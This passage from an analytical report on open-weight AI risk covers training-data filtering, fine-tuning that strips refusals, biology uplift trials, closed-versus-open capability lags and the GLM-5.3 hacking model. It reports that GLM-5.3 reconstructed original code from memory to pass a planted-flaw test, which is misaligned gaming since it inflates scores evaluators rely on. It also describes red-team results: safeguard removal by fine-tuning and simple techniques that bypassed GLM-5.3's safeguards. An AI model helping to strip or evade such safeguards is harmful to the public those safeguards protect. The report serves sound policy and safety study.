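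Wallace and colleagues gave several other reasons they might have underestimated the worst case. Their training data was limited and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model only simple tools, although other researchers had got better results by having several agents divide up the work. They also did not restore the hazardous biology material that OpenAI had removed from the original training data. Wei and colleagues' experiments with a hacking agent, described earlier, suggest that better software can considerably improve an existing model's performance even on a small budget.

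The study is still much stronger evidence than a refusal rate. It supports the claim that a capable attacker could not easily have made gpt-oss much more dangerous than o3 with the methods of 2025, but it does not cover later methods or larger budgets. The ratchet objection also has support from Wallace and colleagues, whose results helped OpenAI decide to release gpt-oss. They warned developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level "without any clear step change improvements".

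### Leaving hazardous material out of training

If fine-tuning reveals knowledge that refusals had hidden, one defence is to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, tested this in "Deep Ignorance" by training language models from scratch, some with texts on potentially dangerous biology and some without. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

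The researchers filtered the training data in two steps. A program first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of hazardous topics. More than 90% of documents were not flagged and were kept without further checks. A small language model then selected which of the flagged documents to remove, so that ordinary biology papers would not be removed just for mentioning pathogens. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the second step and removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training.

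The standard multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge has four options per question, so guessing should score 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They discarded every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions. They also used a format that did not show the model the options together, and in this format the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models' scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

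O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models remained resistant after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier defences, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of these is circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing when a hazardous topic comes up. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text made circuit breaking ineffective, but it did not supply the knowledge that filtering had kept out.

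When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models could still use it as well as an unfiltered model could. Circuit breaking helped against this, so it complements filtering. But an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied passages defeated every defence they tried. Training models on deliberately false biology texts did not improve on filtering and often increased the models' scores on the hazardous questions.

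O'Brien and colleagues noted that someone who can find the right passage with a search tool can also read it without a model, so the model may offer little uplift in such cases. This marginal reasoning is fair when the person lacks a fact, but less convincing when they need help understanding the passage or working out why an experiment failed.

OpenAI's results from filtering were less encouraging. The company filtered hazardous material from the training data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues found no clear difference in biology scores between gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model with similar general abilities whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. This finding is compatible with that of O'Brien and colleagues, who tried to remove nearly all coverage of their target subject, because halving the coverage may still leave plenty for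 a large model to learn from. "Open Technical Problems" suggests that the details of the filtering may explain such differences, but notes that developers rarely publish enough of them to check.

"Open Technical Problems" concludes from the research so far that filtering works for broad scientific fields, but not for simple tendencies such as toxic language or for narrow scientific topics. It is unknown whether filtering can work for hacking, because the knowledge attackers need is closely tied to what programmers and defenders need. It is also unclear whether larger models, which learn more from less data, would need much stricter filtering. The "Deep Ignorance" models were small and were not meant to compete with the best models of their size.

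### How durable the defences are

"Open Technical Problems", published in March 2026, says that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can at most make the process too expensive or difficult for most people. Such a defence would be valuable if everyone who wanted to misuse a model had to remove the safeguards themselves, but it is much less useful if one skilled person can do it and share the result. People already share thousands of models without safeguards.

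*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, 2025) uses several case studies to show that tests of safeguards' durability can easily make them look stronger than they are. It recommends limiting each claim to a precisely described attacker, and *Deep Ignorance* largely follows this recommendation. Its fine-tuning attack lasted about 17 hours on two AI chips, which is more than earlier studies had tried but much less than the attacker with a million-dollar budget in OpenAI's study could afford. The result therefore doesn't show that the safeguards would withstand that attacker.

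Few developers had adopted tamper-resistant safeguards by late 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) found none in the open-weight models of Meta, xAI, Alibaba or Z.ai.

### Few developers test for open-weight risks

In a review published in May 2026 by RAND, an American research organisation, Paskov and colleagues argued that developers mostly use tests designed for closed models, which fail to account for the additional risk factors of open weights, such as other people's ability to modify the model. Only one of the 37 model families fully met the review's four criteria for what they call proportional evaluation, meaning evaluation that takes these factors into account.

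That result measures how developers evaluate models, not how dangerous the models are. A small model that could not help anyone build a weapon may meet none of the four criteria and still be safe to publish. A developer that met only some of the criteria may still have done useful testing, though most of the families met none. The finding is most worrying for the strongest models, because a serious danger could go undetected if a test is missing.

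Cost is part of the explanation, because only a company with expert staff and considerable computing power can run a study like OpenAI's. People also keep publishing modified versions of existing models, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that the computing needed for fine-tuning makes it hard to test thousands of them. It calls for shared infrastructure that balances thoroughness with efficiency. A sensible start would be to require worst-case tests only for models whose abilities in a dangerous field come near those of the strongest open model. Most releases would then need only a cheap preliminary test, as long as the test did not count refusals as a lack of ability.

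### Replies from the advocates of openness

Advocates of openness can reply that closed models have the same weakness. OpenAI sells fine-tuning of some of its closed models, and Amazon has offered it for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. "Open Technical Problems" acknowledges that in several of the tampering studies it cites, researchers attacked models through such services. In a letter defending open weights, Microsoft (2026) adds that closed models can be breached, be misused or "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that openness lets many people find flaws and build safeguards.

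This reply justifies correcting the baseline. If a closed model with a fine-tuning service already gives misusers an ability, an equally capable open model adds less risk than a comparison with a fully locked model suggests. But the company that runs the service can inspect customers' training data, test the resulting model and close their accounts. It can also withhold fine-tuning from its strongest models, so the correct baseline is the strongest model people can fine-tune, with those controls in place. Microsoft is right that outsiders can build safeguards for open models. These help hospitals and businesses that want to use them, but a misuser can leave them off.

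Defenders of the 2024 framework can point out that it already counts customisability, including the ability to train away refusals, and that its finding about image models depended on that factor. The fine-tuning objection therefore does not refute the framework.

The framework does not require anyone to test a modified model. Kapoor and colleagues ran their bug-finding test on ChatGPT and Llama 2 as released. This was reasonable because neither model was likely to refuse the request, but gpt-oss would have scored zero on the biology questions if tested the same way. The framework's fourth step, on evidence of marginal risk, should explicitly require comparing models in the most dangerous form that the attacker identified in the first step could produce.

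One reply is that removing refusals adds no ability the model lacked. The research largely supports this. The version OpenAI fine-tuned for hacking barely improved on the original, which had no refusals to remove, and the models in "Deep Ignorance" still lacked the knowledge filtered out of their training data after extensive fine-tuning. Critics are therefore wrong if they suggest that anyone can cheaply turn a weak model into an expert. The reply also implies that properly testing a model's abilities without refusals may reveal most of the danger.

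However, the reply is not entirely true. Wallace and colleagues attributed the improvement in biology partly to the loss of refusals and partly to greater ability, since they had also trained the model to search the web and work on specialist material. More importantly, a person who wants to misuse a model can only use the help it provides, so removing its refusals makes it more useful to them even if its knowledge stays the same.

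How much the objection matters therefore depends on how strong the safeguards were at the start. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay critical of open models, says many companies release them with few significant guardrails. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* made a similar criticism in August 2026 of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which was only a few months behind the leading closed models in ability. If a model hardly refuses anything, testing it as released already shows most of what someone misusing it would get. Fine-tuning makes the biggest difference to a model like gpt-oss, which its developer carefully trained to refuse, so ordinary test results could be most misleading for such models.

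## Capabilities expected in future models: human trials and measured lags

Even a worst-case study like OpenAI's covers only an existing model, while release norms and laws stay in place as new models arrive. A government that bases its rules on a finding of little marginal risk in this year's open models will later apply those rules to models that nobody has trained yet. Advocates of restricted release therefore argue that such a finding can be correct and still be a poor guide to policy.

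The main worry is biological weapons. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that if open-weight models could significantly help amateurs make such weapons, around 100,000 more people would die each year on average than if only well-guarded closed models had that ability. Most of these deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which by the essay's figures killed about 30 million people. The essay calls the estimate quite uncertain, because it depends on how many fairly competent people would try. But even an extra 0.1% chance of such a pandemic each year would mean 30,000 more deaths a year on average. Researchers have run trials with volunteers to try to detect whether models have reached this level before an attack shows that they have.

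### The quarrel over an early experiment

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, used a then-current model to study a danger they expected from later ones. They asked 17 people around Boston, from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, to find out how someone could obtain a pandemic virus. The participants had one to three hours and put openly malicious questions to two versions of Meta's Llama 2. The ordinary chat version almost always refused, while a version that developers had fine-tuned to answer anything nearly always tried to help. All but one of the participants found the fine-tuned version much more useful. Nobody produced a workable plan, though one person came very close.

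Gopal and colleagues reasoned that a future model with reliable safeguards would refuse openly malicious requests, so they simulated one by making such requests to Llama 2. They then extrapolated from its answers to what a more capable model would provide. Removing the refusals by fine-tuning had cost about $200. They concluded that publishing the weights of sufficiently capable models would spread the means of acquiring pandemic agents, however good the original safeguards were. They proposed making developers liable for catastrophic misuse.

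The experiment had no group that used only the internet, so it measured how much the refusals mattered but not how much either version of Llama 2 added to a search engine. *Propaganda or Science*, an essay by a defender of open models, criticized the whole field mainly for this kind of omission. Like Bommasani and colleagues, its author wanted evidence that a model provides information people could not easily get elsewhere, and that lacking this information is a significant obstacle to making a weapon.

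The essay's author checked every citation about biological risk in the 2023 paper by Seger and colleagues and judged that none gave good evidence for withholding weights. The best were statements from Anthropic, which rested on data no outsider could examine. The author called the result an "illusion of evidence" and put the new work by Gopal and colleagues in the same category.

In reply, one of Gopal's co-authors agreed that an internet-only group would have made the experiment more rigorous, and that without one it did not show that existing open models significantly raised the risk from non-experts. The co-author stood by the claim about future models, so critics asked what the experiment had contributed to it. Each side also accused the other of blurring present and future models. Defenders of openness complained that safety researchers shifted between the two and never specified which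 future systems they would allow anyone to publish. Safety researchers said their opponents kept refuting a claim about current chatbots that no serious paper had made.

Both complaints were fair. Gopal and colleagues showed that removing refusals was cheap, which supports the objection about fine-tuning, but they assumed that later models would be capable enough to matter. That may well be true, but one experiment on one model cannot show how fast abilities are growing. Anthropic at least gave a dated forecast. In 2023 it judged that the advantage a model gave over the internet alone was "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and that the danger could become real in two to three years.

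### Trials with a control group

Two trials in January 2024 supplied the missing comparison. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a RAND study in which teams played attackers. The trade site AI CERTs describes the design. Teams of three spent up to 80 hours planning an attack in one of four scenarios, using either the internet alone or the internet and one of two language models. Judges then scored each plan's feasibility on a nine-point scale. Plans made with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average, and RAND concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk. According to DailyAI, no team produced a workable plan, and Mouton warned that later models might still close the knowledge gap.

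In OpenAI's trial, Patwardhan and colleagues gave 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students, written tasks about creating a biological threat. Those with GPT-4 and the internet did slightly better than those with the internet alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Neither trial was large. RAND had only 15 teams, and Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that experiments like RAND's should guide further research and not be treated as definitive. Both trials also tested only what people could write down, although much of the difficulty in biology lies in carrying out the work.

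Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, moved the test into a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked without guidance for eight weeks in summer 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. They had to choose their own methods and pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

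The main measure was whether a participant completed three tasks that stand in for the core stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with models did so (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant. The models may have helped with parts of the work. On the easiest of the three tasks, growing cells, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, a slight hindrance, to 2.62 times.

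### What a null result rules out

The trial had less power to detect an effect than its size suggests, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the share of finishers from 6.6% to about 12%. The result makes a fivefold improvement very unlikely, but it is compatible with anything from models considerably lowering the success rate to models more than doubling it.

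A larger trial would have narrowed that range, but it would not have settled what the next models will do. The reasons people failed are a better guide to that than the number who failed, and Hong and colleagues found evidence of two reasons. The first is bad advice. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Better models should make fewer such mistakes, and the researchers note that newer systems built for biology already do. The second is a lack of manual skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that people learn some laboratory skills best by watching someone else. More accurate written answers do little to help with those skills. The low uplift of 2025 is therefore likely to rise with better models only to the extent that bad advice, rather than a lack of manual skill,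 held participants back.

The participants may also have used the models badly. They had four hours of training, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture to them. But people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Future users may need less skill at asking questions. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, who expects AI agents to take a question in ordinary language, run specialised biological tools and explain the results, a setup that none of the three controlled trials tested.

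In some ways, the trial was easier than a real attack would be. Participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one product from start to finish. So even a large improvement in a later trial would not show that novices could make a weapon. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, and write that policy "cannot be a static determination based on current models".

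Anthropic's 2023 forecast was for some time between 2025 and 2026, and the trial took place at the start of that period. The trial gives little support to the idea that models had by then removed the main obstacles for novices, and it is some evidence that the company expected too much too soon. The best estimate is still a modest improvement, so the trial does not show that the danger was imaginary. The three controlled trials do not establish a trend, because they measured different tasks with different kinds of people. Showing a trend would require repeating the same trial with each new generation of models.

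Hong and colleagues gave their participants closed models with the safety classifiers switched off, so the trial reasonably approximates what people could do with an open-weight model of the same ability. This raises the question of how soon such a model will appear.

### The lag as a forecast

Assessors can use the capability lag to forecast what open-weight models will be able to do. If the lag is six months, open-weight models should reach a given level of ability six months after closed models do. This partly answers the objection about future models, because assessors can study that level of ability in closed models before open-weight models reach it.

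Most estimates of the lag come from matching models' test scores and counting the time between their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compared models on hacking, using 70 short tasks with five attempts at each, and simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. One of these networks takes 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February. On the 32-step network, it got as far as a closed model from the previous November. AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

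Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives a similar figure for October 2026 on its results page *Open-weight models*. It combines hacking tests into a single index and finds when the best closed model first reached the score of the best open one, which was then Z.ai's GLM-5.3. It also has a broader index for general ability. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a third estimate for hacking, from Lyptus Research, based on how long a person takes to do the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, did a similar calculation for other tasks in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

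Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a general index that puts models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, measures the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing so. It separates benchmarks with public questions from those with private questions.

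| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | General, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | General, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
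| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |

The estimates agree more closely than they first appear to. Raschka's figure depends heavily on the day it is measured. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. A lag measured at a release will usually be shorter than one measured later.

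The difference between public and private benchmarks matters more. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and their models then score better than they would on unfamiliar work. According to the 17-benchmark analysis, the lag on real tasks is probably even longer, though private tests may overstate the lag because the companies that host open models for them sometimes run the models slightly badly. AISI likewise thinks it slightly underestimated open models, because it did not tune its setup for them.

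None of the lags in the table were measured for biology, so applying them to the laboratory trial involves some guesswork. But a four-month lag would mean that open-weight models had roughly matched the trial's models by the end of 2025, before Hong and colleagues published.

A constant lag in months does not mean a constant gap in ability. If the length of the tasks that closed models can complete doubles every D months, and open models are L months behind, then:

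ratio of task lengths = 2^(L/D)

Lyptus Research found that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. It also found that open models lagged closed ones by 5.7 months, so closed models could complete tasks about twice as long. Mozilla's figures, a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months, imply tasks 1.74 times as long. If progress speeds up, the same lag will mean a larger difference in capability.

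### Whether the gap will hold

All these estimates measure how long ago closed models had the abilities that open models have now. A forecast requires an estimate of how long open models will take to match current closed models. The largest jumps in ability are the hardest to predict. In April 2026, AISI saw two of the largest it has recorded, from the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Adding a lag of four to seven months puts open-weight equivalents between August and November 2026, but AISI cautioned that its measurements did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

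Nathan Lambert objected to this kind of projection in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects. Anthropic had announced Mythos that month and given only a few partners access, and critics of open models warned that the world's software would not be ready for an open-weight version. Lambert replied that they wrongly treated the gap between open and closed models as static. He expected the best open models to fall further behind in overall ability, and called a delay of 6 to 18 months a "total blessing" that gave society time to watch the strongest models while open ones thrived. He also recalled that the alarms over GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 had passed.

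His second argument was that an attacker needs not just the weights but also software that gives the model effective tools and enough computing power to run it. Lambert guessed that a model the size of Mythos would need about 100 H100 chips, at a cost of around $10,000 a day, though he asked readers not to rely on the figure. Far fewer people can pay for that than can download the weights. He thought an open Mythos would strengthen the best attackers but would not give every teenager on the internet a usable weapon.

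This argument works well for amateurs but less well for organised criminals or states, which can afford $10,000 a day. An attacker who rents time on a shared service pays much less. AISI estimated that one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. A hosting company might notice the attack, so the high cost of private hardware still offers some protection. But that protection fades over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models within a year or less.

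Lambert was right that the gap is not static, but it soon narrowed instead of widening. After Moonshot presented Kimi K3 in July, he wrote in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that the gap had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from an earlier, debated estimate of six to nine. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had estimated that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that Kimi K3 arrived only ten weeks later. AISI also found a narrower gap than the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025.

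The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap had been growing since January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 nearly caught up. Mozilla, however, found that open models were doubling their task length every 3.9 months. If both of Mozilla's trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. These trends cannot all continue, so basing a policy on any one of them would be rash.

Lambert himself had doubts about hacking. He thought open models might keep up there even while falling behind elsewhere, because developers can teach a model to program from public code. He accepted that hacking might turn out to be a red line, and asked for studies of the gap in that field and of how much Mythos was helping defenders. If the results were bad, he also wanted studies of ways to monitor and perhaps regulate narrow abilities. So he and his opponents disagree less about principle than about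 how soon open models will reach that line.

### Stronger closed models as a defence

Some forecasters think the lag makes open models fairly harmless, because closed models will always be better and will protect people from open ones. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* quotes a version of this argument from Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario "AI 2027". He thought a minor laboratory might publish a model in 2028 equivalent to the best one from February 2027. He expected that by then an "army of superintelligences" would probably discover any terrorist group using it to build a biological weapon, but he added that he was not confident.

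The essay's author replies that this defence amounts to worldwide surveillance of people who use open models, which few leaders in AI will advocate and no country could impose alone. The author also doubts that the defence would arrive in time, since models are already starting to help with biology and the superintelligent defenders do not exist. The measured lags support that doubt, because being able to complete tasks twice as long is a real advantage but far short of the overwhelming superiority that Kokotajlo described.

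The argument is more convincing for hacking, where defenders can use the lag to prepare. Even there, they would have only four to seven months to find the flaws, write the repairs and get people to install them. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare. Uren (2026) inferred that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep such abilities out of the wrong hands, and thought that progress in open models had made the debate over Mythos moot. Uren's conclusion goes too far if defenders can still use a few months well. In biology, where defences take longer to build, defenders could do much less in that time.

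### Whether monitoring can act in time

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, advised against restricting open weights for the time being. It wanted the government to collect evidence and act if the evidence pointed to danger. The agency wrote in *Public Safety*, a chapter of its July report, that no current model, open or closed, gave people more help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons than the internet did. It thought that future models might, especially if they became much better at multi-step reasoning. It also accepted that the release of weights "cannot feasibly be reversed".

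NTIA's claim about current models was stronger than the evidence for it. The chapter repeatedly cites the RAND study, which tested two models on planning. But the agency clearly separated present from future models, which many participants in the earlier debate had not done, and it named a warning sign in advance.

The sign appeared almost at once, when OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length, in September 2024. DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a comparable model, 130 days later, so a government that had decided to act on better reasoning would have had about four months to do so. Based on current evidence, acting then would have been too early, because even the stronger reasoning models of mid-2025 gave the novices in the laboratory little help.

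Waiting for firmer evidence, by contrast, risks acting too late. Hong and colleagues began their trial on 26 June 2025 and published on 18 February 2026. That gap of nearly eight months is longer than every lag in the table except the one for private benchmarks. If the trial had shown a dangerous improvement, open-weight models of the same ability would probably have been in circulation already, and nobody could have recalled them. Benchmarks are much faster. AISI published its results on GLM-5.2 within weeks of release. But laboratory results have fallen well short of what benchmark scores suggested.

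Monitoring can prevent a release only if detecting a danger and acting on it take less time in total than the lag between closed and open models. Suppose a trial takes five months, a government needs four more to respond, and open models are six months behind. The response comes three months late. If testers get access to the closed model four months before the public does, the response comes one month early. The government would save more time by deciding in advance which results would trigger which restrictions.

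Early access is feasible in principle, since developers have their models for some time before releasing them. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the scores in the comparison earlier with private models. If so, anyone allowed to test those models would have more warning, but a government that learns of them on release day would not.

A national agency also controls only part of the supply of open-weight models. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model in December 2026 was Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind the leading closed models. The best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Even if an American agency stopped the next Ergo at the right time, people who wanted a more capable open model could still download Kimi.

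## GLM-5.3: what the release of a model with strong hacking skills showed

At the end of August 2026, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model almost as good at attacking software as one that Anthropic had declined to sell in April. Critics of open release had warned of such a release for months. That autumn was the first chance to compare both sides' predictions with events.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

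Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. According to *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026), the company withheld the model from commercial release and instead gave trusted defenders access through a new program, Project Glasswing. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and web browser, according to the Idaho National Laboratory (INL). Project Glasswing's partners, mostly large technology and security firms, went on to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

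Some specialists thought the alarm over Mythos was misplaced. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without it. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, was more worried about Z.ai's previous model. Saxe argued that no single task limits most of the criminal economy, but that a hacking agent criminals can run privately could help them with many tasks at once. However, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) noted that the AI-written attack code defenders had found in real use so far was poor.

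Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities, and considered it so capable that it decided to delay publishing the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used it under controlled conditions. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models and have set no end date for this requirement, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

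Z.ai could also argue that the release would help defenders. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), the company reported that the model had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity and some that were about 40 years old. Z.ai launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code for weaknesses, alongside the model.

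### What the assessments found

On 17 September, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, published an assessment that called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which counted how often the model could build a working exploit, a program that uses a flaw to carry out an attack. GLM-5.3 built 50 working browser exploits in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

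Fasano and colleagues also tried to get past the model's safeguards with simple techniques, which worked 64% to 100% of the time, depending on the simulated test. The same techniques never worked on the safeguarded Claude models. These percentages matter less for open weights, because people who host such a model themselves can circumvent even robust safeguards, as CAISI's parent agency, NIST (2026), had noted of GLM-5.2 in July. Weak safeguards mainly help people who lack the skill to do this, and by the end of September even they could find unrestricted versions online, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026), a French news summary. It also reports that Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, built a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40 at Z.ai's own prices.

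Two later evaluations found the model unusually strong. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). Irregular, an AI security company, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, each requiring a series of dependent steps. It refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

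Completing three attacks out of 13 is still far from reliable. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular also tested whether the model could spot flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. In roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which made the planted flaw easier to see. Closed models do this too. High scores on familiar code may therefore overstate how well a model would do on a company's private software. Memory can't explain how the model found decades-old flaws that nobody had reported, but the count of those flaws comes from Z.ai.

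The choice of test also affects how GLM-5.3 ranks. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well models find known vulnerabilities, just ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8% (*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3*, 2026). But Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed it well behind the leading closed models on Epoch AI's combined index. An assessor who relied on CyberGym alone would have concluded that GLM-5.3 had caught up with those models.

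### Three baselines, different verdicts

The result of the marginal-risk test for GLM-5.3 depends heavily on the baseline. The table compares it with closed models twice, once with their safeguards and once without, because ignoring the safeguards reverses the result.

| Baseline | Evidence | What GLM-5.3 added |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier open-weight models | More than double GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits | A large jump in ability |
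| Closed models, counting only ability | 50 browser exploits, against 56 for Mythos Preview | Nothing |
| Closed models with their safeguards and access limits | Simple techniques usually defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards and never the Claude models' | A great deal, for people those controls would have stopped |
| Technology of 2023 | Anthropic describes Mythos Preview, from 2026, as the first model to build sophisticated exploits on its own | The largest increase |

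The moving baseline, which critics usually expect to be lenient, was strict for GLM-5.3 because the model was so much better than the open models people already had. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3, which Moonshot had published in July, reached the most serious outcome on none of 41 tasks, while closed models averaged 20. A developer that honestly compared GLM-5.3 with Kimi K3 could not have called the added ability small. The release is therefore a poor example of a ratchet that works through steps too small to notice. The ratchet does apply to later releases, since another open model with the same hacking skills would now appear to add nothing.

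The comparison with closed models depends on how well their controls work in practice. Saxe cites Anthropic's own reports of criminals using Claude in break-ins and of an espionage campaign that an AI system largely carried out, so these controls don't stop everyone. Anthropic says the filters on its public model Fable 5 are designed to prevent some harms but not others. Mythos Preview had a stronger protection than any filter because most people couldn't use it. GLM-5.3 gave nearly the same skill as Mythos Preview to anyone with enough computing power or a willing hosting company.

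GLM-5.3 is a very large advance on what software could do in 2023, but a smaller one on what skilled people could do. When Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of automated bug-finding as low in early 2024, attackers had fuzzers, Metasploit and chatbots that could recognise a recently published flaw. Even in early 2026, Anthropic reported that a Claude model had built only crude browser exploits, in a few cases, and that these worked only after testers had removed some of the browser's normal protections. But skilled people could build sophisticated exploits long before any model could. An intelligence agency that already employed such people gained speed and lower costs from GLM-5.3, while an amateur might gain an ability that had been out of reach.

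All four rows compare abilities. To estimate risk from any of them, an assessor also needs to know how many people will misuse the model and how much of the damage defenders will prevent. The dispute therefore soon turned to actual attacks.

### Lambert's reply and the events of October

Nathan Lambert had argued in April that an open Mythos would not arm every teenager. On 6 October, over a month after GLM-5.3 became available, he wrote in a post called "The cyber risk discourse is broken" that he saw "little public evidence that much has changed". He suggested that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos itself as open weights in April, the world would have been more or less fine. He thought attacks would have increased, but as an acceleration rather than a step change. He said the critics had in effect predicted that current open models would cripple computer systems, a falsifiable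 claim that set them up to be wrong.

Two weeks later, a series of security emergencies became known as "Black October". Le Fil IA's *Octobre noir* (2026) lists the main ones from 21 and 22 October, including a critical flaw called PHP2Shell in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, and another in the code-hosting software GitLab that had been there since 2014. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that a leak made the PHP flaws public before fixes were ready.

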